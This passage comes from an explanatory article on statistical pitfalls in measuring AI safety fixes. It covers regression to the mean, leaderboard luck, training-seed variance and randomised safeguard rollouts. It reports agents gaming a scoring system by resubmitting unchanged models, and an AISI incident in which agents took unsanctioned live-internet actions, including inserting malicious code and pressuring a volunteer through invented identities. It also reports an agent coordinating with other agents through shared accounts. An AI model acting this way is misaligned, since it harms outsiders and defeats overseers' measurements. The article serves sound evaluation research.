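
If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can estimate the 40% using empirical Bayes, as road engineers do with crash counts. This requires at least two recorded attempts by the old model on many of the prompts, because one pass or fail per prompt doesn't show how much failure rates differ between prompts.

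Comparing the fixed model with an unchanged copy can't correct for a fix that alters the judge's mistakes. Zhang cites Eiras and colleagues, who found that small changes in the style of a model's output raised a judge's rate of missed harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. If extra training makes a model more polite, the judge might miss more of its harmful answers, making the fix look better than it is. People can check for this by reading a sample of both models' answers without knowing which is which.

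At temperature 0, the unchanged copy will repeat its failures almost exactly, so it will seem that no fall should be expected without the fix. But any training, even if unrelated to safety, changes the model slightly everywhere. If that affects answers in the way that rewording a prompt does, some of the original failures will disappear and new ones will appear among the prompts that the evaluator threw out. The evaluator would credit the fix with the failures that disappeared and miss the new ones. Evaluators could check for this by testing several rewordings of each prompt, or by adding a placebo, which is a third copy given the same amount of training on unrelated material. They would need more than one training run of each kind, since runs also differ by chance.

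### When a fix fits only the test cases

Developers may keep adjusting a fix until the 1,000 kept prompts pass. The model could then learn to refuse those prompts and little else. A fresh run of the unchanged copy won't reveal this, because the copy will still fail on 40% of the kept prompts. The comparison will therefore show a real improvement on those prompts, but not whether it extends to others.

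Evaluators guard against this by holding some cases back. They could divide the 1,000 prompts at random, give 500 to the developers and test both copies on the other 500. If many of the prompts are nearly identical, it's better to hold back whole types of prompt.

Holding cases back does not correct for regression to the mean. The 500 held-back prompts were also selected because the model failed on them once, so the unchanged model would fail on only about 40% of them if tested again. An evaluator who compared the fixed model's failure rate on these prompts with the recorded 100% would again count regression to the mean as an effect of the fix.

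A fix can work well on the test used to develop it and still fail on others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to make small language models safer. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and saw scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

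Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams working on requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Each team improved its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was within 3 points of zero. In the main experiments, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the top-ranked method for each of the ten types of failure also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark.

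A model that refuses everything would also pass a test on held-out cases, so the test needs harmless prompts too. In the HarmBench team's results, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%.

### What published studies compared

Three mitigation studies from 2026 avoid the simplest version of the error, which is to compare a model's results after a fix with the original failures used to select the test prompts.

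*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the usual procedure, but only in preparing its training data. The system attacks a small model with thousands of prompts and samples several responses to each. It uses the prompts that produced at least one unsafe response to develop further attacks, and trains the model on pairs of its own better and worse responses. The researchers then use separate benchmarks to test the original and trained models. Some of the selected prompts probably produced an unsafe response by chance, which may waste training effort but doesn't bias the test.

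Saha and colleagues report a 41.2% improvement in safety on one group of benchmarks and 35.0% on another. The main limitation is that they first trained the models on harmful answers to remove the models' existing safety training, so the gains don't show how much the method would add to a model that still had it.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that starts from a single known failure. The system generates groups of similar prompts, each with 20 harmful and 20 harmless ones, and uses the model's failure rates on earlier groups to decide what to try next. It doesn't appear to drop the harmful prompts that the model handled safely. Some groups become test sets, and one of these contains only types of prompt that the system left out of training.

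The write-up includes the original model's results on the same test sets, but it's unclear whether they come from fresh responses. If they don't, the bias is probably small, since a prompt could be included even if the model hadn't failed on it. The system also reduced sycophancy from 68.0% to 42.0% on an outside benchmark. Its questions weren't selected based on this model's errors, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the drop.

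Chen and colleagues used whole benchmarks, so their results avoid the drop in failures expected when only failed prompts are retested. But for each type of failure they chose the model with the most room to improve, and they don't mention measuring its baseline again afterwards. With benchmarks averaging about 200 examples each, luck would have lowered the chosen model's average score by only about 2 points, even if they had been choosing among five equally safe models.

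Picking the highest-scoring method causes a bigger problem. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each type of failure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the best result is biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

Some of the agents tried to exploit this. The researchers' monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 submissions as cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged models, resubmitted in the hope of scoring higher by chance. One agent described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three in its ranking, but Chen and colleagues excluded all the cheating attempts from the methods they reported.

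For further testing, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to make the choice, they needed another test. They used Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test, and ran it on both the original and the fixed models. They had not selected anything by its Petri score, so the luck that put a method at the top of the ranking couldn't raise its score on this test.

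Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, but a method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, at 5.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit. Luck in the ranking could also have contributed. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for a model's real-world behavior.

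## Testing safety measures on selected models and on systems in use

Developers select whole models as well as prompts. Two training runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different models, because a random seed sets such things as the order in which the model sees its examples. Suppose a developer trains a model 20 times, tests every version for unsafe behaviour and picks the worst one to repair. On average, the versions fail on 20% of test prompts. Their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what 100 randomly drawn prompts would give.

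The measured rates then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of 20 normally distributed values lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the worst version should score about 9.3 points above the average, or 29.3%. Real differences account for 36% (9/25) of the variance, so if the developer tested the same version again, it would be only about 3.4 points above the average, at 23.4%. A repair that did nothing would seem to lower the rate by about 6 points. About one time in ten, the version picked as the worst is safer than average.

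A longer test helps more here than it does with a single patient, because a developer can keep adding prompts.

| Prompts in the test | Worst version's excess failure rate | Excess on a retest | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

Otherwise the remedy is the same as for selected prompts: keep an unrepaired copy and test both versions afresh.

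### Models at the top of a ranking

A model that tops a ranking has usually had some luck, so its score tends to be too high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess on 14 benchmarks for language models. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They used samples smaller than the benchmark, because full-sized ones give unreliable estimates when models are nearly tied, and then scaled the result to the benchmark's actual size.

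The top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, and the largest error was on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Half-sized tests exaggerate the problem because the winner's score is more inflated when there are fewer tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The correction treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for chance variation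 in generating them.

These benchmarks measure ability, but safety rankings may be even less dependable. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score for six models on four benchmarks at 0.25. With that reliability, we would expect a model that scored 8 points safer than average to score only about 2 points safer than average on another set of comparable tests. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be worthless or quite good.

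Developers can add to the inflation by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. The researchers tried this by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

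The gap between the identical copies was well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Some of the gap between the two variants may reflect a real difference between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from this practice at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. New votes do act as a retest, but if the votes that led to the choice stay in the average, another 3,000 votes will only halve the inflation. If more than ten models had been tested in parallel, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

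### Equal training as the control

When the safety measure is further training, the control should be a copy of the same starting model, given an equal amount of training without the safety component.

An untrained copy is the wrong control because even training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on general questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the trained models complied substantially more often than the originals.

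Suppose a company trains a model for customer service and mixes in some safety examples. To measure the effect of those examples, it also needs to train a second copy of the original model on the customer-service data alone. If that copy fails on 30% of unsafe requests and the model trained with safety examples fails on 15%, the safety examples have halved the failure rate. Comparing the trained model only with the original, which fails on 10%, would make the safety examples seem harmful.

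The control's training data also matters. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with the model's own, the model's safety declined much less. A control trained only on the model's own answers would stay safer than one trained on new material, so the safety component would look less effective than it is.

In reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards for good answers, researchers can train the control model with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which this control changed the conclusion. A mathematics model gained 29.1 points on a test after training with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones, so the correct rewards added only 7.7 points. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers disagree about the reason.

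The control must also start from the same point in training as the treated model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints, or saved stages, of one model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the two checkpoints gained different amounts.

A matched control sometimes confirms that a measure worked. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek. Afterwards, 24% of one model's answers were not in the requested format. Reinforcement learning cut this to 2.5%, while random rewards made no difference.

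Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the same idea to the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of text. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, they added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training text. In multiple-choice scenarios, this model chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary text.

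The extra documents alone can't explain the improvement, because a third model was trained on just as many documents about AI systems behaving badly and picked the harmful action 51% of the time. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the improved model hadn't merely learned the scenarios in its documents. After Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same standard safety training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was still 34% to 9%.

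Outside evaluators can rarely make this comparison for a commercial model. The ideal control would be a version trained without safety data, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that developers withhold such versions from the public.

### One model or a method

Comparing a repaired model with an unrepaired copy shows what the repair did to that model. A claim that the method makes models safer also covers models that nobody has trained yet. To test that claim, the developer has to repeat the training several times with the safety component and several times without it. The sample size is then the number of training runs, just as it is the number of patients in a clinical trial. Testing one run on 10,000 prompts measures that run precisely but leaves the sample size at one.

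Repeated training runs can differ by more than the effects researchers hope to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek reasoning test. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions.

They calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, they would need about 11 runs in each arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. An effect of 3.2 points would require about 40. These numbers are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the larger effect could require anywhere from about 3 to about 400 runs in each arm.

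Safety scores vary in the same way. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the trained model complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Part of this gap comes from randomness in the responses. The researchers also chose this gap because it was the largest, so a repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller one.

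The most detailed measurements come from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of text, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with different random seeds. They sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 safety-trained models to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

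The choice of text accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models gave in, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. These shares are rough, but about half of the variation seems to have come from chance in training.

Chance in pretraining affected which jailbreaks worked even more. The success rates of individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between two models that shared a pretraining run. The correlation was 0.81 between models pretrained separately on the same text, and only slightly lower, 0.78, between models pretrained on different text. The best of 91 attack templates against one model was also the best against a separately pretrained model in only 27% of pairs. A fix aimed at one model's worst jailbreaks may therefore miss the worst jailbreaks of its successor, even if the developer changes nothing else.

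A developer who will use a method on only one pretrained model can start every run from that model. A more general claim requires several pretrained models, each trained both with and without the safety component. The evaluator can then subtract one result from the other for each model, which cancels out differences in the models' original safety, and see how much the effect varies between models.

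More prompts can't make up for too few runs. In the 20-version example, the developer would need about 16 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement with a 100-prompt test. With 1,600 prompts it would need about seven, and with unlimited prompts it would still need about six, because the runs themselves differ.

The developer should also choose at random which versions get the safety training. If it trained the worst ten of the 20 versions and used the best ten as controls, the groups' average scores would start about 7.7 points apart. On a retest the gap would be only about 2.8 points even if the training had no effect, so the training would seem to have improved scores by nearly 5 points relative to the controls.

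Repeating disappointing runs in only one arm has a similar effect. If runs vary as much as those of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, a team that trains two models with a new method and reports the better one will raise its score by about 2.5 points on average. The reported model may really be better than the other, but the fair comparison is with the better of two controls.

Few teams have the resources for many training runs. *SHARD* (2026) generated five sets of responses from the same trained models because retraining them from several seeds wasn't possible. This measures random variation in the responses but not in training. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, and each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their error bars cover variation across question wordings, not across training runs.

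A few runs can be enough when the effect is very large. *DACE* (2026) trained a model with each of two competing safety methods, using three seeds per method. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper treated slight differences in how well the model followed ordinary instructions as noise. All the runs started from the same model, so the methods may compare differently on others.

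The 36-point drop that Tice and colleagues found is also much larger than the differences between seeds in the other studies, though those involved different models and tests. Repeating the experiment may take less computation than the original, because they got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training. Several runs could therefore share the first nine-tenths, and would show how reliably the method works on that one partly trained model.

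### Safeguards added after an incident

Operators often add a safeguard to a system in use because something has gone wrong. If there are few problems over the next few months, they tend to credit the safeguard.

Suppose a company's AI agent causes minor incidents at a constant average rate of four a month. The worst month of a year will have about 7.5 incidents, just by chance. If the company responds to that month by adding a filter that does nothing, it should still expect about four incidents the next month, so the filter will appear to have cut incidents by nearly half.

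A quiet period is even weaker evidence that a safety measure worked when incidents are rare. If a serious incident happens every two years on average, the six months after one have a 78% chance of passing without another, even if the company changes nothing. The company would need about six years without an incident to have good evidence that the rate had fallen.

The safeguard may also change how many incidents people notice. Better monitoring can uncover problems that used to go unrecorded, so a useful monitor may seem to make a system more dangerous. A safeguard can also seem more effective than it is if staff search the records thoroughly after an incident and then return to their usual routine, because they will notice fewer problems.

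### Introducing a safeguard at random

A company that can't give a new filter to all its customers at once could introduce it in random order, as the clinic could with its diet. The expected fall after a bad month would then cancel out when the company compares customers who have the filter with those still waiting for it.

Such a trial is difficult because there are few incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a filter that halves the incident rate, the company would need to wait for about 47 incidents among the customers without it. If half the customers go without the filter and together have two incidents a month, that would take about two years. The company could count something more common, such as attempts that a later check blocked, but a filter that reduces those won't necessarily prevent serious harm.

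Attackers can also distort the comparison by switching targets. Suppose each half of the customers normally faces 100 attacks, and the filter's only effect is to divert 20 of them from protected customers to unprotected ones. The protected half then faces 80 attacks and the unprotected half 120. The filter seems to have cut attacks by a third, but the total is still 200, and the apparent benefit will vanish when every customer has the filter.

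AI agents can also influence each other across the two groups. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes an agent that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. If evaluators had randomly given a safeguard to some of these agents, an unprotected agent could have affected what the protected ones did. Evaluators would need to randomise whole groups of agents, with no contact between groups, much as a diet trial might randomise whole medical practices.

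### When nobody should go unprotected

Withholding a safeguard can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. A patient on a waiting list for a diet can consent to the delay and bears the risk herself. But if a company removes a filter from half of its accounts, the people harmed may be strangers to the account holders.

AISI found this out in July 2026, while testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. To see the models' full abilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer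 refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

The incident shows the danger of testing without safeguards, but not how much the safeguards would have helped, because AISI had no comparison runs with the classifiers on. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 35 runs. These counts are not a sound comparison between the models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents built on what others had left behind.

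AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. If its next tests run without incident, that alone won't show which of these changes worked, or whether any did.

A delayed rollout can still be acceptable when the harms are minor. Customers lose little by waiting three months for a filter meant to stop an assistant being rude, if nobody knows whether it works or how many legitimate requests it will block. Both groups can keep every existing safeguard, so the lottery decides only who gets the new one first. This reasoning doesn't justify switching off a proven safeguard or delaying one that might prevent serious harm to outsiders.

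A contained test avoids most of the danger. The evaluator simulates the outside world, with no connection to the real one, and randomly chooses which runs have the safeguard. Agents can then misbehave in the control arm without affecting real people. If 8% of runs go wrong without the safeguard, as in AISI's test, and the safeguard halves this rate, the evaluator needs about 550 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is far more than the 122 runs in AISI's test, but adding runs is easier than recruiting more patients for a medical trial.

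Agents may behave differently in a contained test that imitates the real system. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that their actions were real. The test should at least use the same surrounding software as the real system, because the task-splitting software that Gringras tested lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points.

Simulation with old records takes even fewer resources. A company can run a proposed filter over past conversations and count how many known incidents it would have caught and how many harmless requests it would have blocked. This puts nobody at risk, but it doesn't show how people and agents would react to the filter, for example by rewording a blocked request and trying again.

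When a real-world test is necessary, the company can guarantee protection to every account above a risk cutoff and estimate the effect from accounts below or around it, as in the designs for patients who must all be treated. It can also assign protection by lottery among accounts of middling risk. These designs are harder to use here than in medicine. Low-risk accounts may have so few incidents that the company can learn little from them about what would happen in high-risk accounts without protection. An attacker who learns how the company scores accounts can also stay below the cutoff by spreading suspicious requests over several accounts.
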